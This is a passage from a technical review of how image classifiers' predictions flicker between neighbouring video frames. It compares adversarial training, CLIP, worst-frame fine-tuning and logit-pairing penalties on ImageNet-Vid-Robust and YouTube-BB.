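Ignoring the labels shrank the drop by a third for R-FCN and by about a tenth for the other two detectors, so Shankar and colleagues' statement that it does not improve the drop is slightly too strong. Most of the drop remained in every case, so a detector that always named its objects correctly would still place or lose boxes erratically. A method that stabilises only the labels would not reduce this part of the flicker.

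### Do adversarially trained networks flicker less?

The adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 had the best published results against norm-bounded attacks on ImageNet when Shankar and colleagues chose it. Its training used no video. Their main table lists its gap on ImageNet-Vid-Robust as 12.4 points, but the accuracies in the same row differ by 13.5, and the preprint's appendix also lists 13.5. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a larger gap of 15.0 points, although with 1,109 anchors, sampling error alone could explain the 1.5-point difference. On YTBB-Robust, which has almost twice as many anchors, the two models' gaps differed by 2.8 points, which is less likely to be due to chance.

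A small gap doesn't by itself show that a network is accurate, since a network that answered "dog" to every picture would have no gap. The preprint's appendix also lists an ordinarily trained ResNeXt-101, which is a fairer comparison than the ResNet-50. The ResNeXt-101 was right on 73.3% of anchors and 57.2% of windows, a gap of 16.1 points. The adversarially trained network's gap was 2.6 points smaller, but its accuracy on windows was 16.4 points lower.

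Whether the adversarially trained network changes its correct predictions less often than the ordinary ResNet-50 depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it misclassified at least one frame in the window for 25% of the anchors it had classified correctly, compared with 22% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On YTBB-Robust, the rates were 19% for the adversarially trained network and 23% for the ordinary one.

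The adversarially trained network looks somewhat better than other networks of similar accuracy. VGG-11, an older convolutional network, was right on 57.3% of anchors and 41.3% of windows. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was three points lower on anchors but almost the same on windows. Shankar and colleagues put its advantage over comparably accurate networks at about 3%. But AlexNet, a small network from 2012, reached 57.3% and 43.6% after fine-tuning on video, so ordinary training on frames achieved about the same gap between anchors and windows with higher accuracy.

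### Separating steadiness from accuracy

Results from a single network are weak evidence. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares 204 ImageNet networks, including many adversarially trained ones, on both video datasets and several other collections of unmodified images. It uses two measures that separate robustness from accuracy.

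Effective robustness compares a network with others of the same original accuracy. The researchers plotted worst-frame accuracy against original accuracy for ordinary networks and fitted a line. They first transformed each accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If β gives the worst-frame accuracy that this line predicts, the effective robustness of a network f is

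$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{worst}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big)$$

Relative robustness compares a network f′ that has had some special training with the ordinary network f from which it derives:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{worst}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{worst}}(f)$$

Effective robustness and relative robustness can have opposite signs, as they do for the adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 from the previous comparison. Its original accuracy was 54.3%. A line through VGG-11 and SqueezeNet, a small network that was right on 49.8% of anchors and 31.7% of windows, predicts a worst-frame accuracy of about 37% for a network at that level. The adversarially trained network reached 40.8%, so its effective robustness is between three and four points on this crude estimate. Its relative robustness, measured against the ordinary ResNeXt-101, is about minus 16 points.

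Taori and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. The adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Those based on ResNet-50, which allowed a direct comparison, averaged 4.3 and 3.9 points, and their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Adversarial training on pixel changes thus makes a network steadier than other networks of equal accuracy, but usually leaves it with fewer fully correct windows than the ordinary network. Anyone who needs correct labels on every frame would generally do better to keep the ordinary network, at least on scenes like those in ImageNet-Vid.

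However, the benefit is fairly specific to nearby frames. Across networks with some special training or extra data, effective robustness to attacks correlated at 0.84 with effective robustness on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and at 0.70 with that on the worst frames of YTBB-Robust. The correlation was −0.04 for ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs that imitates the ImageNet test set. This may be because attacks and neighbouring frames both test whether a network gives the same answer for two pictures that look alike, while ImageNetV2 contains entirely different pictures. ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, was an exception among the new-image tests. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on it.

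However, a high correlation is a poor guide to what training will achieve. Robustness to JPEG compression had a correlation of 0.80 with worst-frame robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, nearly as high as for attacks, yet the network that Shankar and colleagues trained on JPEG compression had no smaller gap than the ordinary one. Taori and colleagues give a similar example of a network trained on altered colour saturation. It lost 1% of accuracy when the saturation changed, while an ordinary network lost 12%, but on video it lost 18% and the ordinary network lost 19%.

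That example also bears on Gu and colleagues' finding that robustness to colour changes closely tracks robustness on video. More accurate networks do better on both tests, so the two scores rise together even if neither ability causes the other. When Taori and colleagues corrected for accuracy, they found weak correlations for colour changes. They add that the frames in the earlier study had not gone through the same human review, which may explain some of the difference.

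### CLIP and later networks

CLIP, which had no adversarial training, showed the clearest improvement in the table. It learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In zero-shot use, it compares a picture with written class names and picks the best match, without further training on labelled examples of those classes. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the largest version classified 95.3% of anchors and 89.2% of windows correctly. It misclassified at least one frame in the window for about 6% of the anchors it had classified correctly, compared with 17% for the fine-tuned ResNet-152.

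CLIP's lead was much smaller on YTBB-Robust, where its gap was 6.7 points, compared with 8.2 for the ResNet-152, whose original accuracy was only 2.3 points lower. Some of CLIP's robustness may therefore accompany its high accuracy, as it does for ordinary networks. Shankar and colleagues left the causes to future work because training such a network was too expensive for most researchers.

CLIP's robustness may come from the amount of data it was trained on or from the way it is used. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested a network trained on Google's JFT collection of labelled images, without any text. They matched its original classes to those of ImageNet instead of fine-tuning it. On ImageNetV2 it had about as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP, although its ImageNet accuracy was about five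 points lower. A version of CLIP with a newly trained final layer had no effective robustness. They also found that networks pretrained on large datasets showed effective robustness in the middle of fine-tuning but gradually lost it, even while their accuracy on both test sets was still rising. The experiments did not include video frames, but if the result carries over, fine-tuning a large network on video could remove some of the robustness that made it attractive.

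A large dataset does not guarantee steadiness either. In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, which predates CLIP, only one network trained on extra data combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on the worst frames. It was a version of EfficientNet-L2 trained with 300 million additional images that another network had labeled. Its effective robustness was 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

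Other researchers have used the two datasets to test whether learning from video improves robustness. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced Visual Invariances* (2019), a network trained on YouTube videos and ImageNet together had a slightly smaller gap than one trained on ImageNet alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. *Representation learning from videos in-the-wild* (2020) reports smaller gaps in three of four comparisons. The paper treats a smaller gap as greater robustness regardless of accuracy on the anchors, the kind of comparison effective robustness was meant to replace.

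*Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2022) makes a more direct comparison with adversarial training. Its method, VITO, pretrains a network on unlabelled video. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a network trained against attacks of limited Euclidean norm fell far short of VITO's gains. Training on natural changes in video therefore seems to help more on this test than training on pixel attacks, although the two networks' training also differed in other ways.

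Scores on either dataset for networks from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find and may not exist. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap remains in the newest networks, and CLIP's results are too old to show this.

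## Fine-tuning on the worst nearby frame

Ordinary fine-tuning on video lowers the average loss over all frames, but worst-frame accuracy depends on the hardest frame in each window. Training on that frame is the most direct way to apply adversarial training to video. Shankar and colleagues tried this in the version of their paper presented at the 2021 International Conference on Computer Vision, but the experiment isn't in their 2019 preprint. The accuracy gap fell by more than half, but accuracy also fell by more than half.

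### The loss and one training step

Let xₜ be a frame of a training video and yₜ its label. The set N_k(xₜ) contains all frames within k steps of xₜ whose labels match yₜ. If f is the network and L the usual training loss, the worst-frame loss is

$$\hat{L}\big(f(x_t),\,y_t\big)=\max_{\hat{x}\in N_k(x_t)} L\big(f(\hat{x}),\,y_t\big)$$

One training step looks like this:

1. Take a frame xₜ with label yₜ.
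2. Collect the frames within k steps before and after it, together with xₜ itself, and discard any whose label differs from yₜ.
3. Run the remaining frames through the network and compute the loss of each.
4. Pick the frame with the highest loss.
5. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and take a small step that lowers it.

In practice, a program would do this for a batch of anchors at once and average their highest losses.

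Suppose k is 2 and the anchor shows a fox. One of the four neighbours has the label "sheep", so the program discards it. The network gives "fox" a probability of 0.90 on the anchor and 0.85, 0.92 and 0.40 on the three remaining neighbours. The losses are 0.11, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.92, so the program uses only the last frame for this update because it has the highest loss.

The paper also uses N_k for the test windows, where it means the neighbours that people judged similar to the anchor. In training, membership in N_k depends only on the labels.

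Choosing the worst frame in each window also makes the program use its training data very unevenly. According to Shankar and colleagues, ImageNet-Vid has 1,181,113 training frames from 4,000 videos, and their ordinary fine-tuning used all of them. Suppose every frame serves as an anchor in turn and k is 10. A frame with a brief spike in its loss is then the worst frame in all 21 windows that contain it, so the program trains on it 21 times in one pass through the data. Many other frames never have the highest loss in any window. If losses varied independently from frame to frame, the program would use only about one frame in 11. Real losses change more smoothly, so the program uses more frames than that, but it still skips the easiest moments of each video.

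### A smaller gap and a much less accurate network

The experiment used a ResNet-50 and the ImageNet-Vid-Robust test set. The last column of the table is the ratio of worst-frame to original accuracy, which is roughly how often a network that classifies the anchor frame correctly also classifies every other frame in the window correctly.

| ResNet-50 | Original accuracy | Worst-frame accuracy | Gap | Ratio |
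|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on video | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 points | 0.78 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 points | 0.81 |
| Worst-frame fine-tuning | 36.2% | 29.8% | 6.4 points | 0.82 |

Shankar and colleagues call the drop in accuracy drastic and put it at 31.3 points on the anchors and 22.7 points on the worst frames. These figures match the difference from the network that had no training on video. But the reported reduction in the gap, from 15.1 to 6.4 points, is relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Relative to that same baseline, accuracy fell by 44.6 points on the anchors and 35.9 points on the worst frames. This comparison is more useful because both networks trained on ImageNet-Vid and the main intended difference was the loss function.

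The fall is too large to be explained by which anchors happen to be in the test set. The 95% intervals for the worst-frame network are 33.3% to 39.1% on the anchors and 27.1% to 32.5% on the worst frames. However, these intervals don't account for differences between training runs, and the main results include only one network trained this way. They include none for YTBB-Robust, perhaps because most frames in YouTube-BB have no label of their own.

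### Is the smaller gap a sign of progress?

Shankar and colleagues suggest that the smaller gap may make this loss promising for future work, but the ratio in the table gives little support for that. Converted to counts, the results show that the network with ordinary fine-tuning was right on about 896 of the 1,109 anchors and failed somewhere in the window for 167 of those, or 18.6%. After worst-frame fine-tuning, it was right on about 401 anchors and failed somewhere in the window for 71 of those, or 17.7%. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point, and the standard error of the difference is more than two. Fewer windows went from right to wrong mainly because fewer started with a correct anchor.

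A classifier that always gives the same answer has no gap between original and worst-frame accuracy. A less extreme example starts with the network given ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing its answers with wrong ones on every frame of a randomly chosen 55% of the windows lowers original accuracy to 36.4%, worst-frame accuracy to 29.6% and the gap to 6.8 points. The published figures were 36.2%, 29.8% and 6.4 points. One could therefore produce almost the same numbers without making the network steadier on any window.

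There is also a reasonable argument that the worst-frame network is robust for its accuracy. Its ratio of worst-frame accuracy to original accuracy is 0.82, which is unusual for a network with an original accuracy of only 36.2%, because the predictions of weak networks usually change more between frames. In the preprint's appendix, a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered contrast had an original accuracy of 38.3% and a worst-frame accuracy of 23.3%, a ratio of 0.61. AlexNet without training on video reached 49.4% and 32.0%, a ratio of 0.65. A line through these two results, on the logarithmic scale that Taori and colleagues use for effective robustness, predicts a worst-frame accuracy of about 22% at an original accuracy of 36.2%. The worst-frame network did eight points better. On this rough estimate, its effective robustness is at least as high as the average for adversarially trained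 networks on the same test set.

But the network with the deliberately spoiled answers would also score almost eight points, so effective robustness can't resolve the question either. The measure compares a damaged network with networks that are weak for other reasons. An undersized network is a little uncertain about many pictures, so small changes switch its predictions back and forth. A network that has stopped recognising half of the classes may be consistently wrong on those and behave normally on the rest.

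Accuracy for each of the 30 classes would help distinguish these cases. If the network is close to 80% on some classes and close to zero on others, it has stopped recognizing some classes without becoming steadier. If accuracy is mediocre on every class and the ratio is still 0.82, training probably did reduce flicker, but with a very large loss of accuracy. It would also help to count the windows in which the predicted label never changes, whether or not it is correct, and the number of different labels the network predicts.

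Even a real gain in steadiness would have been of little use at this accuracy. A perfectly steady network that is right on 36.2% of anchors is also right on 36.2% of windows, while the ResNet-50 with no video training was right on 52.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 65.7%, which is the figure to beat for anyone who needs correct labels on every frame.

### Possible causes of the collapse

The published figures don't show why accuracy fell so far. The paper's main text doesn't state the value of k used in training, the learning rate or the number of passes through the data, and it refers to a supplement for the details. Its conclusion presents networks such as CLIP as the exception to otherwise discouraging results and doesn't return to the worst-frame loss.

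Two of the researchers also covered the test sets in their doctoral theses. The abstract of Shankar's *From Distribution Shift to Kernel Methods* reports the accuracy drops but doesn't mention any attempt to reduce them through training. The abstract of Dave's *Open World Object Detection and Tracking* (2021) also stresses that networks often fail on a similar nearby frame, even after training for robustness to attacks or artificial damage. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the worst-frame experiment or used the same loss since.

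The explanations below are therefore hypotheses, and several may be true at once. Measuring worst-frame accuracy on the training windows would take little compute and would narrow them down. If this accuracy is also low, the network never learned the training objective, which points to the optimisation or to contradictory labels. If it is high, the network fitted its training windows but failed on new videos, perhaps because taking the maximum left too few different frames to learn from.

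#### Training windows that nobody reviewed

The training rule checks only labels, so frames with motion blur, sudden camera movement or half-hidden objects remain in the training windows, and taking the maximum may select them.

Human reviewers of the ImageNet-Vid test candidates rejected 16% of the anchors and 19% of all frame pairs as unsuitable. Accepted anchors lost an average of 0.8 neighbours. If each window that lost any frames lost four, a fifth of the accepted anchors had at least one rejected neighbour, and about a third of all windows, including those with rejected anchors, would contain an unsuitable frame. If the training videos resemble the test videos, about a fifth of the frames used in ordinary fine-tuning are unsuitable, yet it still reaches 80.8%. Training on the worst nearby frame would raise that share to at most a third, which seems too small an increase to explain the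 fall to 36.2%. The human review also did little to narrow the fine-tuned ResNet-152's gap, so unsuitable frames cause only a small part of a well-trained network's failures.

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by reviewing the windows from a few hundred training videos, then fine-tuning one network on all the frames and another on only the accepted frames. A quicker check would be to have an ordinary fine-tuned network choose the worst frame in each of 500 training windows, then ask people how many of those frames are unsuitable.

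#### Bad labels that the maximum selects

A wrong label can do far more harm under the maximum than under the average, as the example of the sheep in front of the fox showed. ImageNet-Vid has labels for every frame, so errors copied from one frame to the next should be less of a problem than in YouTube-BB. But frames with more than one labelled object are a problem for the loss.

In testing, any correct label counts, but the worst-frame loss as printed has a single label yₜ. Suppose a dog and a cat are both in the picture, yₜ is "dog", and the dog walks into the background while the cat comes towards the camera. "Dog" is still a correct label for the last frame, so the frame stays in the window. A network that answers "cat" on this frame would pass the test but get a high loss in training, and the maximum would select this frame. In another window from the same video, yₜ might be "cat", and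 training would then penalize the answer "dog". Ordinary fine-tuning has the same conflict but gives such frames no extra weight.

Researchers could easily test this by restricting training to windows with only one labelled class, or by changing the loss to accept any label present in the frame, as the evaluation does. For isolated errors of other kinds, they could train on the third-highest loss in each window instead of the highest. If accuracy recovers, one or two bad frames per window were responsible. A tail average would be a weaker test because it only reduces the influence of those frames.

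#### A failure of the optimisation

Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against strong attacks learned to give the same answer for every image. The worst-frame loss can favour uninformative answers in the same way, even in a larger network such as a ResNet-50. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on 20 frames of a window and 0.01 on the remaining frame. Its average loss is 0.27, but its worst-frame loss is 4.61. A network that gave all 30 classes the same probability would have a loss of 3.40 on every frame, so its worst-frame loss would be lower even though its answers are useless.

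The loss may well push the network towards vague predictions early in training, when many windows still contain a bad mistake. The network could instead remain useful and lower its highest losses by becoming less confident while still ranking the right class first. If its predictions did become vague, the average worst-frame loss on the training windows would settle near 3.4, or somewhat lower if some classes are more common than others.

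The worst frame also produces a larger gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct label's score is proportional to one minus that label's probability. In the example, this is 0.99 on the worst frame and 0.09 on average over the window, about a tenfold difference. A learning rate that suits ordinary fine-tuning could therefore be much too high, unless the optimiser rescales its steps. For the ordinary ResNet-50, Shankar and colleagues searched rates between 0.001 and 0.00001 and chose 0.0001, with batches of 32 frames and ten passes through the data. A new search for the worst-frame loss should include lower rates.

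Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses throughout, is another possible cause. During training, it rescales each internal signal using the signal's mean and spread over the current batch. At test time, it uses running averages stored during training. A batch of 32 frames taken from windows of 21 covers only two or three videos, whereas 32 separate frames can come from 32 videos. If the program runs the windows through the network in training mode, the stored averages may fit ordinary test pictures badly. Freezing the averages at their values from before fine-tuning would show whether this matters.

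The starting point may also matter. A network normally gets a new final layer with random weights when it switches from the 1,000 ImageNet classes to the 30 video classes. That layer's large early errors can damage what the rest of the network learned from ImageNet, and training on the worst frame makes those errors larger. Researchers could train the final layer alone before changing the other weights. A better option would be to begin with ordinary fine-tuning and add the worst-frame loss afterwards. Worst-frame training would then start at 80.8% and 65.7%, and regular testing would show whether worst-frame accuracy rises above its starting value.

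The choice of which weights to fine-tune could also affect the result. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning strategies on six datasets and finds a consistent trade-off between accuracy and robustness to attacks. Updating only peripheral weights worked best on simple tasks, while updating layers that carry more information worked better on complex ones. The study compares the strategies by their whole curves of accuracy against robustness. A similar curve for worst-frame training, with one point for each stage of training, would be much more informative than the single published result. The study also found that robustness to data from outside the training distribution closely tracks accuracy. If neighbouring frames behave more like such data than like attacks, a method that gives up this much accuracy is unlikely to produce more windows in which the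 model is right on every frame.

#### Windows that are too long

Larger windows contain larger changes. Gu and colleagues found that the closer two frames are in time, the more likely both are to be classified correctly. Shankar and colleagues found more errors on frames further from the anchor in both of their test sets. Their human review removed errors mainly at the larger distances, but the training frames had no such review. A high value of k could therefore fill the windows with frames that no longer resemble the anchor.

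A fixed k also covers very different lengths of time. Frame rates in ImageNet-Vid range from 9 to 59 per second, so ten steps can span from 0.17 to 1.1 seconds in each direction. The shortest videos last 0.44 seconds, and a single window can cover one completely. Defining the window in seconds would remove this variation.

Still, the windows used in testing extend ten frames in each direction, and ordinary fine-tuned networks get most of them right. If training used the same k, window length alone would hardly explain the collapse. Long windows could still make one of the other problems worse, for instance by including more bad frames in the maximum. A possible remedy is to start with a small k and increase it during training, as some researchers do with attack strength.

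The clearest experiment would repeat the training with k set to 0, 1, 3 and 10. With k = 0, the worst-frame loss is the ordinary loss, so the program should reproduce the 80.8% and 65.7% of ordinary fine-tuning. If it doesn't, the code or the settings are wrong. With k = 1, the three frames in a window are usually almost identical, so the maximum loss should be close to the average. A collapse at k = 1 would therefore suggest that the optimisation is failing, while a gradual decline as k grows would suggest that the additional frames are the cause.

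## Adversarial regularisers tested on YouTube frames

In 2019, Gu and colleagues tried a milder approach than training on the worst nearby frame. They trained networks on single frames, added penalties that other researchers had designed to defend against adversarial attacks, and tested whether the networks became steadier on neighbouring frames. Some networks improved by about one percentage point, but no penalty helped all of them.

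### Anchors, neighbours and the measure

The frames come from YouTube-BoundingBoxes (YouTube-BB), which has 380,000 video segments of 15 to 20 seconds showing objects in everyday settings. Gu and colleagues split the videos into training, validation and test sets, divided them into continuous shots of one object, and sampled 56,209 anchor frames, each from a different shot. Every anchor has ten neighbours, five before and five after, at 15 frames per second, so the window extends a third of a second in each direction. Gu and colleagues trained the networks only on anchors and used the neighbours only for testing.

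The study covers 12 convolutional architectures, from MobileNet-V1, a small network for phones, to the much larger Inception-ResNet-V2. Gu and colleagues trained each one twice, once from random weights and once from weights already trained on ImageNet. The networks that started from random weights reached accuracies between 72.5% and 80.4%, and the pretrained ones reached between 83.9% and 88.7%. ImageNet networks that were not trained on YouTube frames lost an average of 27% in accuracy on this task.

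The measure is the probability that a network f is right on a neighbour x′, given that it is right on the anchor x with label y:

$$R(f)=P\big(f(x')=y \mid f(x)=y\big)$$

Without this condition, the measure would not show flicker, because anchors and neighbours are ordinary frames from the same videos and so are equally difficult on average. Suppose each of 100 anchors is paired with one neighbour, and a network classifies 80 anchors and 80 neighbours correctly. In five pairs it gets only the anchor right, and in five others only the neighbour. Accuracy is 80% on both sets, but R is 75 out of 80, or about 94%.

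R counts each neighbouring frame separately, so it is far more lenient than worst-frame accuracy. It also depends on unreviewed labels. Each frame has only one label, so a network that switches to another object in the picture counts as wrong.

### Penalties on the raw scores

Three of the penalties come from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). All three act on the logits, the raw scores a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities.

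Adversarial logit pairing compares the logits of an image with those of its adversarial version. For a batch of m images, the training program minimises

$$J(\mathbb{M},\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta)\big)$$

Here J is the ordinary adversarial training loss on the batch 𝕄, which contains both original and attacked images. The function f gives the logits, x̃ᵢ is the attacked version of xᵢ, L is a squared difference and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that an image and its attacked version belong to the same class, but not that they show the same object.

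The penalty resembles the consistency term in TRADES, but the attack raises the loss on the correct label instead of the disagreement between outputs. The penalty also compares logits, which is stricter than comparing probabilities. If a network gives "fox" and "sheep" logits of 4 and 1 on the original, and 6 and 3 on the attacked version, the probabilities are identical because they depend only on the difference between the logits. The KL divergence would then be zero, while the squared difference between the logits is 4 + 4 = 8.

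Clean logit pairing uses no attacks. It splits the batch in half and pairs each image with an unrelated one, usually from a different class:

$$J^{(\text{clean})}(\mathbb{M},\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_{i+m/2};\theta)\big)$$

Pulling the scores of a fox and a sheep together seems a strange thing to do. If the network gives the fox picture scores of 4 and 1 and the sheep picture 1 and 4, the penalty is 18. With scores of 3 and 2 for the fox and 2 and 3 for the sheep, both answers are still right but the penalty is only 2. In effect, the method discourages confident predictions. Kannan and colleagues suspected as much, and so they also tried penalising large logits directly. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, write this third method, logit squeezing, as

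$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{k} L(\theta,X_k,Y_k)+\beta\,\|z(X_k)\|_F$$

where L is now the usual classification loss, Xₖ is a batch of images with labels Yₖ, z gives their logits, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared logits.

It isn't obvious why small logits should make a network steadier. Let g(x) be the correct class's lead over another class, meaning the difference between their logits for image x. Shafahi and colleagues estimate the smallest change per pixel that lets the other class win as

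$$\epsilon_L\approx\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla_x\, g(x)\|_1}$$

The denominator is the rate at which the most harmful pixel change reduces the lead. If "fox" leads by 3 and each brightness level of change reduces that lead by 0.5, a change of six levels is enough to flip the answer. Halving every logit halves both the lead and the reduction per level, so the answer still flips at six levels. Squeezing therefore helps only if it reduces the network's sensitivity by a larger factor than it reduces the lead.

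In the experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, logit squeezing made networks robust only when random noise was added to the training images. On MNIST, a strongly squeezed network trained without noise was right on 64% of ordinary test images and none of the attacked ones. With noise, the figures were 97% and 76%. Kannan and colleagues also relied on noise for their best results with clean logit pairing. Gu and colleagues describe only random cropping and resizing as preprocessing for all their networks, so they probably tested both methods without the noise that had made them look effective.

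### Small gains on single architectures

Gu and colleagues also tested three common techniques from outside this work on logits. Weight decay penalises large weights. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to, for example, 90%, and divides the rest among the other classes. The third technique treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They tried 25 settings for each technique, and all the resulting networks stayed within 1.2% of their original accuracy.

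| Technique | Uses attacks in training | Gains in R that the text reports |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | Yes | 0.8% on MobileNet-V1 |
| Clean logit pairing | No | 1.0% on VGG19 |
| Logit squeezing | No | 1.3% on VGG19 |
| Weight decay | No | 1.2% on ResNet-152 |
| Label smoothing | No | None |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | No | None |

A gain of one point would be useful because it would remove about a third of the best networks' errors, which occurred on only about 3% of neighbours within 0.3 seconds. But the reported gains are the best results from 72 combinations of technique and architecture, and the text gives no margins of error. If no technique worked and chance shifted each result by half a point (one standard deviation), the largest of 72 gains would still be about 1.2 points, which looks similar to the reported gains.

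The small loss of accuracy also limits what can be concluded about adversarial training from this experiment. Strong adversarial training usually lowers accuracy much more. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, for example, the adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 was 19 points less accurate on anchors than the ordinary one. The penalty tested here lowered accuracy by at most 1.2%, so it may have been too weak to affect flicker.

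### A defence that stronger attacks broke

Adversarial logit pairing proved a much weaker defence than first reported. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 16 and took at most ten steps, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training. Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran an attack of up to 1,000 steps against a released model and reduced its accuracy to 0.6% (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). The penalty had made the loss bumpier around each image, so the attack needed more steps but still succeeded.

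Kannan and colleagues replied privately that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports that the released model was trained on clean images plus the pairing penalty. The original paper mainly recommends combining the penalty with adversarial training.

Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested all three methods more widely. On MNIST, a stronger attack with 10,000 random restarts reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 5.0% for a network trained with logit squeezing and noise, and from 62.4% to 4.1% for one trained with clean logit pairing and noise. Adversarial logit pairing did better, keeping 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the best network trained with adversarial training alone. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet,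 adding it to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.2 points.

A method that fails against an attack with 10,000 restarts could still reduce flicker, because nobody chooses video frames to fool a particular network. But Gu and colleagues used adversarial logit pairing as their only example of adversarial training, and because it is weak against attacks, its small effect on video is little evidence about methods that resist them better. Taori and colleagues later found that adversarially trained networks are steadier on reviewed YouTube frames than other networks of equal accuracy.

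### Why similar frames look far apart

Gu and colleagues also tested whether flicker occurs within the range of pixel changes that defences against attacks cover. They took 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart and measured the largest change to any pixel value in each pair. The mean was 213 out of a possible 255, with a standard deviation of 49. Only 1.6% of pairs were within 16, the limit Kannan and colleagues had used.

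In some pairs, the network was right on the anchor but wrong on the neighbour. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of these failures that fit the usual definition of adversarial examples. According to the abstract, 99.9% fall outside the definition, which leaves 0.1% inside, but according to the text, less than 0.01% fall inside.

The smaller figure is also more precise than 10,000 pairs could support. If 3% of them flickered, that would be 300 pairs, and finding none within the limit would only make a true share above about 1% unlikely. Ruling out a share above 0.01% would take around 30,000 flickering pairs. The paper doesn't report how many pairs flickered. Either way, almost all the flicker occurs between frames that differ too much for an attacker with a limit of 16 to turn one into the other.

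This doesn't mean that the frames look different. Imagine a picture of 224 by 224 pixels whose left half is dark, with a value of 20, and whose right half is bright, with a value of 230. Near the edge, one row of pixels and the same row after the camera moves by one pixel are

$$20,\;20,\;20,\;230,\;230 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 20,\;20,\;230,\;230,\;230$$

Only the column at the edge changes, but each pixel in it changes by 210. The largest change is therefore 210, close to the mean that Gu and colleagues measured, even though more than 99% of the picture is unchanged and the average change is less than 1. An attack that changes every pixel by 16 has a much smaller largest change, but its average change is 17 times as big.

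Real edges are less sharp, but a video frame has many of them, and a single pixel can determine the distance. Other measures of distance have similar problems. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plots two of them as a handwritten digit shifts, and notes that small shifts and rotations can produce large distances in every common norm. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can change what people see while the distance stays small.

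Gu and colleagues conclude that robustness to attacks does not directly measure robustness to natural changes. They are right, because a guarantee for changes of up to 16 covers almost none of these frames. But the distances can't show that adversarial training has no effect beyond that limit.

### Translations as a stand-in for video

Labelled video is often unavailable, so Gu and colleagues looked for artificial changes that could replace it. They applied ten kinds to the anchor frames, each at five strengths, and compared the results across the 24 networks. Robustness to small translations correlated at 0.97 with robustness to neighbouring frames. The correlations for changes in saturation, hue and brightness were 0.96, 0.95 and 0.93. They were lower for Gaussian noise (0.65), JPEG compression (0.40) and pixelation (−0.10).

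The translations move the crop within a larger frame, so no empty border appears. In these tests, more accurate networks were also more robust to translation. Gu and colleagues say this contradicts Azulay and Weiss's claim that modern networks are less invariant to shifts. They attribute the difference to the earlier tests' use of shrunken pictures on a large background. The networks handled shifts of 1 and 16 pixels about equally well, probably because they had trained on random crops. They did slightly better with shifts of exactly 4 or 8 pixels, which fits Azulay and Weiss's explanation that networks discard positions at regular intervals.

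With a correlation of 0.97, someone choosing among networks like these 24 could rank them fairly well by testing them on shifted photographs, but the two abilities need not have the same cause. Half of the networks started from ImageNet weights and were more accurate than all the others. If this half scored eight points higher on both tests, the correlation across all 24 networks would be 0.94 even if the two scores varied independently within each half, with a standard deviation of one point.

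Accuracy also affects R directly. A network that is right on 88.7% of both anchors and neighbours makes too few errors for R to fall below 87%. At an accuracy of 72.5%, R could be as low as 62%. Taori and colleagues, who corrected for accuracy, found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 for colour changes. They did not test plain translations, but the closest change they tested, an elastic distortion that moves small regions of the picture, had correlations of 0.58 to 0.75 with worst-frame robustness. Correcting for accuracy may therefore weaken the link with translation less than the link with colour.

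Even a corrected correlation could not show that training on translations reduces flicker, because all 24 networks were trained with random crops.

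## Penalising output changes between similar frames

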